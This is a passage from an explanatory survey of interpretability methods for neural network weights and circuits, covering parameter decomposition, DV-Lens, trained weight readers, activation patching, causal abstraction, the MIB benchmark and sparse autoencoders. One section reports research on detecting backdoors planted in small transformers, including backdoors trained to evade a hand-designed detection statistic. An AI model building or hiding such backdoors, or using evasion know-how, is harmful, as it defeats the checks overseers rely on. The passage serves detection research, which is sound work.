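VPD also adds a penalty to discourage components from doing two unrelated jobs. If a component is fully important at *n* positions in the text, its penalty is proportional to *n* log₂(1 + *n*). For two jobs used at seven positions each, the total penalty is proportional to 2 × 7 × log₂ 8 = 42 if each job has its own component, but 14 × log₂ 15 ≈ 55 if one component does both. The older penalty on importance is 14 in both cases, so it does not favour separating them. Even with the new penalty, Bushnaq and colleagues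 saw signs of components with two unrelated roles, one when the component's input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a large public text collection. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the attention modules and MLPs, but not the two tables that turn tokens into activations and activations into predictions. Of the 38,912 components available, VPD used 9,972. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, had an importance above zero at any one position.

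Using components greatly shortens the description of what the model does on a single token. The 205 components involved take at most 3,840 numbers each, or about 790,000 in total, compared with 28 million weights in the decomposed matrices. The description of the whole model may not be any shorter, since all 9,972 components take between 15 and 38 million numbers. Even 790,000 numbers are far too many for a person to follow, so the components still need short descriptions.

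The researchers checked the split by replacing the model's original weights with the components and measuring the loss on new text. They also expressed each loss as the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Components in use | Loss | Share of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
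| Unimportant components multiplied by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The fourth row is the most relevant to interpretation because it keeps only the components that are supposed to explain each prediction. The rise of 0.23 means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about a fifth. With only these components, the model performs as well as the original did after an eighth of its training computation. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the corresponding figure was 10% when a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a few features) replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They warn that comparing these percentages assumes both models were trained about equally efficiently.

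The adversarial test is much harsher. It measures KL divergence, which is 0 when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. A model that gave each of the 50,277 tokens the same probability would diverge from the original by at most 10.8. A persistent adversary can therefore move the model further from the original than uniform guessing would, by changing only components that VPD had labelled unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to such a search, but argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable.

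They also compared VPD with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate MLP layers using a few features at a time. With each method's standard training, VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective, although VPD held up better when the test differed from the training.

### Attention and edits by hand

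Attention has been difficult to interpret because one operation can be spread over several attention heads. Each head compares a "query" from the current position with "keys" from the positions it can attend to, and the match determines where it attends. VPD does not use the boundaries between heads, and its attention components typically span several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found pairs of query and key components that make the model attend to the previous token, and others that follow the boundaries between phrases. Another pair detects the word "it" together with a verb such as "is".

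Researchers can also assemble components into circuits. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes a circuit that leads the model to score "her" above "his" in "the princess lost her crown". One path appears to carry information about gender from "princess", and another responds to the verb "lost" and raises the score of object pronouns, which include "her". The connection strengths between components are rough approximations.

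An edit is a more direct test, because it commits the researchers to a prediction about the original model. They found a component that responds to the eyes of emoticons such as ";)" and ":(". They replaced its output direction with the one that makes the model predict "o", and the edited model completed emoticons as shocked faces. The edit needed no further training, although the decomposition it relied on had to be trained. The edit affected other text about as little as ordinary fine-tuning did, but it did not perform as well.

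These results come from one small model, about the size of Pythia-70m. Goodfire expects that larger models will probably require further changes to the method. Nobody has yet shown that a model with billions of parameters would need only a manageable number of components per token, or that those components would have short descriptions. The experiments also don't show how much of the small model people can understand. The loss measures whether the selected components reproduce the output, and they could do so without anyone being able to say what each one does.

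### Reading weights by their effect on output words

Another approach uses the model's own weights to find which words they make more likely. *DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes a single column of a weight matrix as its unit. The matrix's output is a sum of its columns, each multiplied by an activation, so a column is the direction the matrix adds to the output when that activation is high.

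Earlier methods multiplied a column directly by the table that turns the model's final activations into word scores. This ignores all the layers in between. DV-Lens estimates what those layers do to a small change and then applies the same table:

change in word scores ≈ *ε* × *U* × *J* × *w*

Here *w* is the column, *ε* is a small increase in its activation, *J* describes how the later layers pass on a small change, and *U* is the table of word scores. *J* depends on the text, so Cui and colleagues average it over a fixed set of prompts. The result lists the words that the column promotes on average and those it suppresses. If the activation is negative, the two groups are swapped.

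Small changes to activations moved word scores in the predicted direction in 98.0% of tests on cases from nine models. Removing, strengthening or swapping the corresponding directions in the weights also shifted the probabilities of the target words as predicted in 21 models. Some columns are easier to interpret than others. One column in Mistral-7B promotes "terrain", "slope" and "landscape" and suppresses "grade", while another promotes "display", "entertainment" and "Choice", which have no obvious connection. Cui and colleagues present these as selected examples, which do not show what share of columns a person could describe.

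Cui and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.904, across 48 models, between capability on benchmarks and a score called DV-Complexity. To compute the score, they sort the columns of each matrix into 32 groups with similar word lists, replace every column with its group's average, and measure how much of the matrix this fails to reproduce. The error is 0 if the columns within each group are identical and approaches 1 if the averages capture almost nothing. DV-Complexity is this error averaged over a model's matrices.

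DV-Complexity does not measure interpretability, because calculating it doesn't require anyone to describe a group or test a description on new text. If it is related to interpretability at all, a high score suggests that a model is less interpretable, since it means that 32 roles summarise the weights poorly. More capable models tend to have higher scores.

The score can also rise for reasons unrelated to what a model has learned. If the columns were random and the grouping ignored their values, the expected error would be 1 − 32/*n* for *n* columns, which is 0.969 for 1,024 columns and 0.998 for 16,384. A wide matrix of random numbers would therefore score close to the maximum. Cui and colleagues interpret DV-Complexity as the richness of a model's functional structure and support this with a theoretical argument linking the error to an increase in predictive loss, but the correlation alone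 could reflect size rather than richness.

### Training a language model to read weights

DV-Lens has to run the model on prompts to estimate *J*, and parameter decomposition runs it throughout training. Some researchers have instead given one network's raw weights to another network as input. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to take such weights as input, from transformers with only about 2,000 parameters.

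Kabra and colleagues first tried to teach a language model, the "reader", to work out a small network's output from its weights and an input. When the reader had to process a whole MLP in one step, its accuracy stuck at 45%. It had learned to ignore the MLP weights, because the activations that bypass the MLP are enough to reach that accuracy. The researchers then split the work into five steps, in which the reader did the multiplications and ordinary code did the rest, and accuracy on new networks reached 99%. This shows that a language model can learn to multiply by weights it receives as input. The exercise explains nothing new about the network, however, because code could do the multiplications too.

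The second experiment looked for backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer when a trigger appears. The researchers trained a reader to answer fixed questions about the weights, such as whether a network has dead neurons. The networks it trained on had ten kinds of harmless defect and no backdoors. They then used its answers to score 100 new networks, half of which had backdoors. The table gives the probability that a backdoored network scores higher than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. It compares the reader with a statistic designed by hand to detect unusual weights in the attention pathway.

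| Backdoor | Statistic designed by hand | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained to evade the statistic | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in last position, largely bypassing attention | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| First position, with a much weaker backdoor | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The statistic does best on the attack it suits but fails on two others, and the reader never does that badly. In separate runs with only first-position triggers, the reader scored 0.93 and caught 94% of backdoors, but it also flagged 20% of clean networks. At that rate, if one network in 100 had a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the reader's warnings would be correct. Kabra and colleagues also conclude that the reader detects statistical signs of a backdoor but does not identify its mechanism. By the definition of parametric interpretability used here, the reader detects backdoors without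 explaining them. Any explanation would have to come from the reader, whose own weights nobody understands.

### The claim that general models can read weights

The readers in *Weight Oracles* needed special training. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three colleagues claimed in a blog post that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and write weights without such training. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Astra worked out from the weights alone that a network had been trained to play the video game Pong. It also wrote the weights of a network that could play Go.

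The most widely reported result was an edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeated its reasoning until it reached the length limit. The news report *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) says the edit changed 131,072 weights in two layers, or 0.016% of the model's total. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. The Russian magazine Инк attributes the gain mainly to the model finishing more of its answers. A similar attempt on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeated itself in this way, produced no significant improvement.

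This edit took far more than reading the weights. Astra had a Python environment and training problems for checking Qwen's answers, and the successful session took about 20 hours. The game experiment had no such tools, but its prompt labelled what each input meant, such as obstacles or reward targets (Ahmed, 2026, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*).

Others soon repeated the game result. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports that the Alan Turing Institute reproduced it with both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Accuracy fell to chance when the weights were shuffled within each matrix, so the answers depended on how the weights were arranged. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, got one of the original examples to work on his laptop with a 27-billion-parameter model.

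Most critics accepted that something had worked but disputed what it meant. Liu and Yang summarise four of these critics. Honnibal objected that the headline combined reading a small network without tools with analysing a larger one by running code. Goedecke argued that simple inspection could match the results on small networks. Toledo attributed the mathematics gain to a weak baseline setting. Singh found that reading the raw weights helped little in predicting what an edit would do. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher, suggested to Hindustan Times that Astra's abilities probably came from training on earlier experiments by people.

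Ahmed's own experiment supports part of the criticism. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, without tools or class names. It did well on local calculations. For example, one stored statistic starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each training update, so Opus correctly inferred from values near 0.9³ = 0.729 that a network had stopped training after about three updates.

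Opus did worse at identifying what the classes meant. One network distinguished ten kinds of object from CIFAR-10, a standard image set in which the vehicles always have the same class numbers. When Ahmed renumbered the classes, Opus still found the group of outputs that belonged together, but it named them by the usual numbering and mistook cars and trucks for deer and horses. For a network that classified satellite images almost perfectly, it labelled the output for trees "frog". Most of these tests were single runs, and working through 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. Still, the tests show that a correct answer about a famous dataset can come from familiarity with the dataset.

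### Reading the weights or running the network

Liu and Yang separated the two abilities that the original claim combined. They trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict deaths among simulated patients, and planted a known relationship in many of the networks, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes a threshold. Astra had to describe the network and write a simpler formula for it. In one condition, it saw the weights but had no tools. In another, it could run calculations with the weights. In a third, it could run calculations but could get only the network's predictions.

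Without tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. Reordering the hidden units and flipping the signs of half of them barely changed its answers, so it was responding to what the weights compute as a whole. At 3,457 weights it became unreliable. It recovered a relationship between two laboratory values in only one of three runs, and it wrote that it could not carry out the calculation it had planned.

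With tools, Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs, including those on the largest networks, and reported none in 21 runs on networks without one. Seeing the weights made no measurable difference to its accuracy. In the 18 runs where it could obtain only predictions, Astra did just as well by choosing good inputs and comparing the outputs, so its success did not depend on parametric interpretability.

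Repairing a network does require its weights, and Astra was worst at this task. It was asked to raise one group's predicted risk by 1.6 on the log-odds scale and leave everyone else's unchanged. With tools, it raised the group's risk by 1.48 to 1.49 but also changed other patients' predictions by about 0.2. A script did slightly better in 0.2 seconds, raising the group's risk by 1.51 and changing other patients' predictions by 0.13.

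These networks had no more than 20 inputs and mostly smooth relationships, which makes them unusually easy to explore by trying inputs. But in a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a backdoor triggered by one particular sequence of five tokens would be hidden among about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences, and trying inputs would almost certainly miss it. Kabra and colleagues built their reader for this case, but so far they have tested it only on networks with about 2,000 parameters.

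## Testing causal accounts of the computation

Well-chosen inputs were enough to reveal what Liu and Yang's small networks computed, but not the steps they used to compute it. Functional interpretability is about those steps, and researchers test an account of them by intervening on the computation.

### Why explain the steps

A functional account describes the steps of a computation in terms of a few intermediate quantities. The case for it is that weights contain too much detail and outputs too little. The absolute-value networks showed that many weight settings can carry out the same steps, and that different steps can give the same outputs.

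Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo a prime, which wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 5, for instance, 3 + 4 is 2. The transformer turns each number into a rotation. With a modulus of 5, each unit would be a fifth of a turn, or 72 degrees, so 3 becomes 216 degrees and 4 becomes 288. These add up to 504 degrees, which is a full turn plus 144 degrees, the rotation for 2. The model then rotates the total back by the angle for each candidate answer and gives the highest score to the candidate that brings the total back to zero.

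The researchers used these quantities to follow the algorithm's development during training. The model first memorised the sums in its training data. It then built up the rotation algorithm while still doing badly on new sums, and its accuracy on them rose abruptly only as the memorised answers disappeared. Someone who tested only the outputs would have seen a long period without progress.

An experiment can also refute the predictions of a functional account, even if no one has explained every weight. Millière and Buckner use a standard from the philosophy of science, under which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Experimenters can rarely do this in a brain, but in an artificial network they can change one activation, hold others fixed and repeat the test on thousands of inputs.

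Intervention also shows whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers altered the activations that seemed to represent the board in a transformer trained on Othello moves, and the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Millière and Buckner add that something counts as a representation only if it can be wrong, and here the model based its predictions on a false representation of the board.

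Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical aims. They divide the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. The tests still depend on outputs, because an intervention is a behavioural test of a model that the experimenter has altered. This is one reason Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, consider the usual contrast between mechanistic and behavioural research misleading.

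### From one swap to a circuit

Most tests of circuits build on activation patching, which takes three runs of the model:

1. Run it on "The capital of France is" and store the activations.
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is", where it should answer "Berlin".
3. Run it on the Germany prompt again, but replace one component's activation with its stored value from the France prompt.

If "Paris" becomes more likely in the third run, the component carries information that the model uses to choose the answer. Researchers often measure the effect on the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Berlin". A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities.

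In most searches for circuits, the nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, and each edge is a path by which the output of one node reaches another. Testing every edge exactly takes a separate run for each, which is too slow for large models. Edge attribution patching estimates all of them from two forward runs and one backward run:

importance of an edge ≈ gradient × (activation on the original input − activation on the other input)

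If the gradient is 0.5 and the activation differs by 4, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 4 = 2. A gradient can give a poor estimate for large changes, so a variant that uses "integrated gradients" averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Other methods learn an on–off switch for each edge, much as Gao and colleagues did for nodes in their sparse models.

A list of important edges needs to be tested as a whole before it counts as evidence for a circuit. Patching and attribution measure the effect of each edge separately, but removing many edges together can have a different effect from the sum of the single removals.

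### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour by itself. To test this, a researcher runs the model on an original input and replaces every activation outside the circuit, often with its value from a counterfactual input, which is a similar text with a different right answer. The share of performance recovered is

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

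Here *m* is the logit difference between the original answer and the counterfactual one. It is measured with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact, and with the whole model intact. If the three values are 3, −4 and 4, then *f* = 7/8, so the circuit recovers 87.5% of the performance.

The share can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. It also becomes unstable when the model hardly distinguishes the two answers. With values of 0.3, 0 and 0.1, a circuit recovers 300% of a difference of only 0.1. Barez and colleagues warn that such values complicate the analysis, and they point to a newer measure that stays between 0 and 1.

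A circuit is complete if it leaves out nothing relevant. The natural test is to replace the activations inside the circuit, keep the rest of the model, and see whether the behaviour persists. If it does, something outside the circuit can also produce it. A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous, so removing any part of it should make it perform worse.

These three requirements can conflict when a model has a backup component. Suppose the logit difference is the larger of two components' outputs, P and Q, and each is 4 when intact and 0 when replaced.

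| Circuit | Share recovered by the circuit alone | Share lost when only the circuit is replaced | Can one part go without loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 0% | No |
| P and Q | 100% | 100% | Yes, either one |

If P and Q are redundant pathways, P alone is faithful and minimal but incomplete, while P and Q together are faithful and complete but fail a simple test of minimality. According to Barez and colleagues, redundant pathways are common enough that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. They also say that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, but give no source for this range.

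In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described the best-known circuit of this kind, in GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Four of its attention heads lower the score of the subject, "John". The researchers replaced these heads' activations with values from sentences in which the subject had a different position or identity. They found that the heads carry information about both position and identity, and that the two contribute roughly additively to the difference between the logits of the indirect object and the subject.

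Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's, so 0 was ideal, and their check for minimality required manual analysis. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) later tried to separate the two signals, the subject's position and its identity. Whole heads were too coarse a unit for this, even though the circuit is one of the most studied in the field. The best match using whole heads assigned position to three of the four heads and identity to the other. Using learned directions within the heads' outputs instead reduced the squared error in the predicted logit difference from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for identity.

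### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

A faithful circuit shows which parts of a model matter but not what they compute. Causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, tests claims about what they compute. The researcher writes a simple algorithm with named variables, maps each variable to a set of activations, and swaps those activations between two inputs, which is called an interchange intervention. If the algorithm describes the model's computation, the swap should affect the model's output in the same way that swapping the variable's values affects the algorithm's output.

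Suppose a model adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm is

*s* = *a* + *b*

output = *s* + *c*

To test the claim that certain activations hold *s*, the researcher runs the model on 7 + 1 + 5, stores those activations, and inserts them into a run on 2 + 3 + 4. If the claim is right, the model should add 8, the value of *s* from the first sum, to 4, the value of *c* from the second, and answer 12. Other accounts of the same activations imply different answers.

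| What the swapped activations hold | Output for 2 + 3 + 4 after the swap |
|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| *a* only | 7 + 3 + 4 = 14 |
| *b* only | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| *b* + *c* | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| The whole answer | 13 |
| Nothing the model uses | 9 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the model's output after the swap equals the algorithm's output after the same swap. Millière and Buckner explain that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network at 100% accuracy and approximates it below that, with the accuracy indicating how closely.

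The result applies only to the variables and pairs that the researcher tested. An accuracy of 100% for *s* would not show how the model adds *a* and *b*, and incompatible algorithms can sometimes pass the same swaps. The choice of pairs also matters. If the first sum is 1 + 4 + 6, then *s* is 5 in both sums and the predicted answer stays at 9, so activations that have no effect on the answer would pass. If the first sum is 7 + 1 + 4, the predicted answer is 12, which is also the full answer to the first sum, so activations that hold the full answer instead of *s* could pass.

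Features need not line up with individual neurons, so the model may hold *s* in a direction that spans many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions. It starts with random ones, swaps activations along them, and adjusts them until the model's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The score must then come from pairs not used in training.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

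Before 2025, researchers mostly evaluated new methods on tasks and measures they chose themselves. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on the same tasks and measures. It uses four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Four of its tasks are identifying indirect objects, adding and subtracting numbers with up to two digits, answering simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions from ARC. The fifth, RAVEL, covers the country, continent and language of cities and is used only in the tests of variables. Researchers submit their circuits or variables for scoring on private test data. For the indirect object task, the private sentences use names and objects that are not in the public data.

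The circuit part of the benchmark measures faithfulness, *f*, at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. One score, the circuit–model distance, is the average gap between *f* and 1 over these sizes, so 0 is best. The other, the circuit performance ratio, is the average of *f*, and higher is better. The table gives the circuit–model distance for four ways of ranking the parts of a model.

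| Ranking method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Llama, indirect objects | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, harder ARC questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| The same, with integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Edge attribution with integrated gradients did best on average over both scores. Ranking whole nodes did much worse, probably because including one node adds all its outgoing edges to the circuit's size.

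Random circuits score about 0.75 because the score averages the gap over all circuit sizes. If a circuit recovers nothing with half the edges and everything with all of them, the gap is 1 over the first half of the range and averages ½ over the second, which gives 0.75. Small circuits have little effect on this average. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with 5% of the edges and everything with 10% would still score about 0.07, close to the best results on several of the multiple-choice tasks. The score therefore depends far more on faithfulness than on minimality.

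The other part of the benchmark tests variables by interchange intervention. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right choice and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right choice is third in a question with choices labelled A to D, and first in a second question with choices labelled W to Z. Copying the position from the second question into the first should produce "A", while copying the answer letter should produce "W".

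The table gives the results for Llama. The first figure in each cell is the percentage accuracy in the best layer, and the figure in brackets is the average over layers.

| Where the method looks for the variable | Position of the right choice | Carried one in addition | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 91 (77) | 65 (54) | 64 (58) |
| Selected neurons | 73 (66) | 58 (47) | 59 (53) |
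| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 65 (58) | 55 (38) | 57 (50) |
| All activations at that place | 68 (46) | 45 (35) | 53 (47) |

DAS performed best on most tasks, as one might expect, because it is the only method that uses the algorithm to learn its directions. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are learned without the algorithm, generally did no better than ordinary neurons.

When the variable was the answer letter itself, swapping all the activations reached 100% in Llama's best layer. Once the letter is present, copying all the activations copies it too, so even this perfect score shows only where the answer is available, without isolating the part of the activations that holds it.

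### What later methods added

A shared task in November 2025 invited other researchers to beat these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight circuit methods from three teams and two methods for finding variables from a fourth team.

One successful circuit method averaged the importance scores of several older methods. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, it raised the performance ratio to 2.43, from 1.85 for integrated gradients. This means that, on average, its circuits separated the right answer from the wrong one more than twice as strongly as the whole model did. The method is useful for locating components that help with the task, but such a circuit does not describe what the model does, because the model also contains components that reduce this separation.

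Nikankin and colleagues developed another method to reduce the circuit–model distance. They noticed that an edge can help on some examples of a task and hurt on others, so they recalculated the scores on repeated samples of the training data and dropped the edges whose effect changed sign. Their circuits had distances of 0.01 to 0.04 on the indirect-object task in all four models. On Llama's multiple-choice questions, however, the distance was 0.45, against 0.14 for integrated gradients. A third method, which scores whole paths through the model, had a distance of 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method appears to depend on the metric.

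The edges that change sign are also a reason to doubt circuits for whole tasks. If an edge helps with one sentence and hurts with another, the model may be handling the two differently, and averaging over them could merge two computations into one circuit. Barez and colleagues describe newer work that looks for a separate circuit for each prompt. This avoids the averaging, but the resulting circuits are no longer meant to explain the task in general.

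Both new methods for locating variables extended DAS with non-linear functions. In the best layer of Llama, the simpler method raised accuracy for a city's country from 64% to 79%, but accuracy for the carried 1 stayed at 65%, the same as with DAS.

### How ablations and test inputs change the score

A circuit's score can depend on what replaces the activations outside it. Suppose the logit difference for the right name is the sum of two components. The first responds to which name is repeated, and contributes 3 in the original sentence, −3 in the counterfactual sentence and 0 on average over all sentences. The second responds to wording that the original and counterfactual sentences share, and contributes 2 in each but only 1 on average. The proposed circuit contains only the first component.

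| Replacement | Nothing intact | Circuit intact | Whole model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| Average activation | 1 | 4 | 5 | 75% |
| Activation from the counterfactual sentence | −1 | 5 | 5 | 100% |

All of these results are valid. The counterfactual replacement keeps everything the two sentences have in common, so the circuit only has to account for the difference between them. With replacement by zero, it also has to account for the influence of the shared wording. Values from an unrelated sentence would disturb the second component as well, so the stricter test, which Gao and colleagues' circuits did not fully pass, is harder than one that uses values from a matched sentence.

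MIB scores every circuit with counterfactual replacements. Mueller and colleagues prefer them because they give each component a value it would take on some input, although values from two different inputs may never occur together in normal use. The methods could use other replacements while searching, and the choice made a large difference. On indirect objects in GPT-2, edge attribution had a distance of 0.03 when the search used counterfactual values and 0.29 when it used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the first search resembles the test more closely. The result does not show that averages give a false picture of the model.

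The choice of counterfactual input partly defines the task that a circuit has to account for. If the counterfactual replaces a name in the sentence with a random one, the circuit has to account for why the model prefers "Mary" to a name that isn't there. If it swaps the roles of Mary and John, the circuit has to account for how the model tells them apart. A component that only tracks which names have appeared could be essential to the first circuit but irrelevant to the second.

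In the addition task, the variable is the carry from the units to the tens. Replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Half the pairs are random, and in about half of those the two sums have the same carry, so the answer should not change. In the other half of the pairs, the answer should always change. Swapping activations with no role in the calculation would never change the answer, so it would score about 25%.

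A different shortcut could score higher. One of the pairs that require a change is 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Removing the carry from the first sum turns 92 into 82, which is also the answer to the second sum. Activations that held the whole answer would therefore pass this pair without representing a carry. If the other pairs of this kind are similar, such activations would score about 50% overall. Llama's 65% is not far above that, and Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success.

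### When a score describes the model

If a researcher chooses the activations in advance and the swaps work on new inputs, the result shows that those activations play the proposed role on inputs of that kind, even if other methods failed to find them. A high score from a search with many adjustable parts is weaker evidence about the model, because the search may have learned the variable itself rather than found it in the model. Arad and colleagues raise this concern about the non-linear methods, since very flexible ones can find almost any variable, including ones the model does not have. The concern is eased a little because the simpler of the two new methods did about as well as the more flexible one, but Arad and colleagues still call for more controls.

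One control is to repeat the procedure on a model that cannot have learned the variable. In an experiment on stories about beakers of liquid, Belinda Li and colleagues edited a model's activations to make it treat two beakers as empty instead of one. The model's text often changed to match, but the edit failed in a similar network with random weights, so the effect depended on what the first model had learned. For circuits, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with those from random sets of the same number of components.

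Low scores are much harder to explain. Llama may have no variable for the carried 1, may encode it in a form the methods cannot express, or may have a variable that the search missed. Gemma's best accuracy with DAS was 35%, but this does not mean that its arithmetic is less interpretable than Llama's. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from tokenization, since Llama stores a number such as 47 as one token and Gemma splits it into digits. The proposed algorithm may be the wrong one for Gemma.

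Comparing methods on the same model and task isolates differences between the methods, but it ranks them by faithfulness, which may differ from success at finding the right circuit. To check this, Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to solve the indirect-object task with a circuit they knew in advance. They measured how often a method ranked a true circuit edge above an edge outside the circuit, where 0.5 is chance. The best attribution method scored 0.81. Exact patching of one edge at a time scored only 0.28, although it had the lowest distance of any method in the original benchmark on the indirect-object task in GPT-2. Exact patching is slow and used fewer examples, and the two models differ, so these results don't prove that faithful circuits are often wrong. They do show that a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

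Some newer methods build a replacement model, in which sparse, more readable features approximate the MLPs, and trace a circuit through it. A circuit can describe the replacement accurately and still miss part of the original model's computation, so researchers also need to test how closely the replacement matches the original.

The benchmark's tests of variables also exclude every example in which the model gets either the original or the counterfactual input wrong. Llama answers about 96% of the additions correctly, so even a perfect score would leave its errors on the other 4% unexplained.

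## Scoring descriptions of internal features

A sparse autoencoder turns a model's activations into a list of features. Researchers don't have to propose these features in advance, as they do the variables tested in an interchange intervention, but they then have to find out what each one represents. The list can contain millions of features, so language models usually write the descriptions and help to check them.

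### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts the activations *h* at one position into feature strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results:

*ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

(squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*) + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

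The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards using few features, and λ sets the balance between them. Each direction has length 1 because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

Training for reconstruction alone would not identify the right features. In the earlier example, two neurons hold three features in directions 120 degrees apart. These directions add up to zero, so the activations (1, 0) can be described either as the first feature at strength 1 or as the three features at strengths 2, 1 and 1. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so the first gives a lower training loss.

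The penalty also makes the reconstruction worse. With λ = 0.2, the lowest total comes from giving the first feature a strength of 0.9 rather than 1, which leaves a squared error of 0.01. Some later designs keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using a penalty, which avoids the shrinkage but still leaves an error.

Feature descriptions, however good, cannot explain what is in the reconstruction error, and even a small error can matter a lot. Suppose the activations are (10, 1), the reconstruction is (10, 0), and the next layer uses only the second number. The squared error is about 1% of the activations' squared length, but it includes everything the next layer uses. Researchers therefore also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the activations and measure the model's loss.

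### Scoring by prediction, detection and effect

The standard automatic score dates from 2023, when OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe neurons in the older GPT-2. The same procedure works for features:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and collect the passages that activate the feature most.
2. Show these passages and their activations to a language model, which writes a short description.
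3. Give a second language model the description and some new passages, and have it predict the feature's activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real values, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Suppose a feature responds strongly to months and weakly to weekdays. The table shows its activation on ten words from new text, alongside the predictions that might follow from three descriptions of it.

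| | April | June | Friday | Paris | Anna | Five lower-case words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Months" | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Months and weekdays" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Capitalised words" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

For "months", the real and predicted values both average 2. Multiplying each word's two deviations from the average and adding the products gives 120. The squared deviations add up to 104 for the real values and 160 for the predictions, so the correlation is 120 / √(104 × 160) = 0.93.

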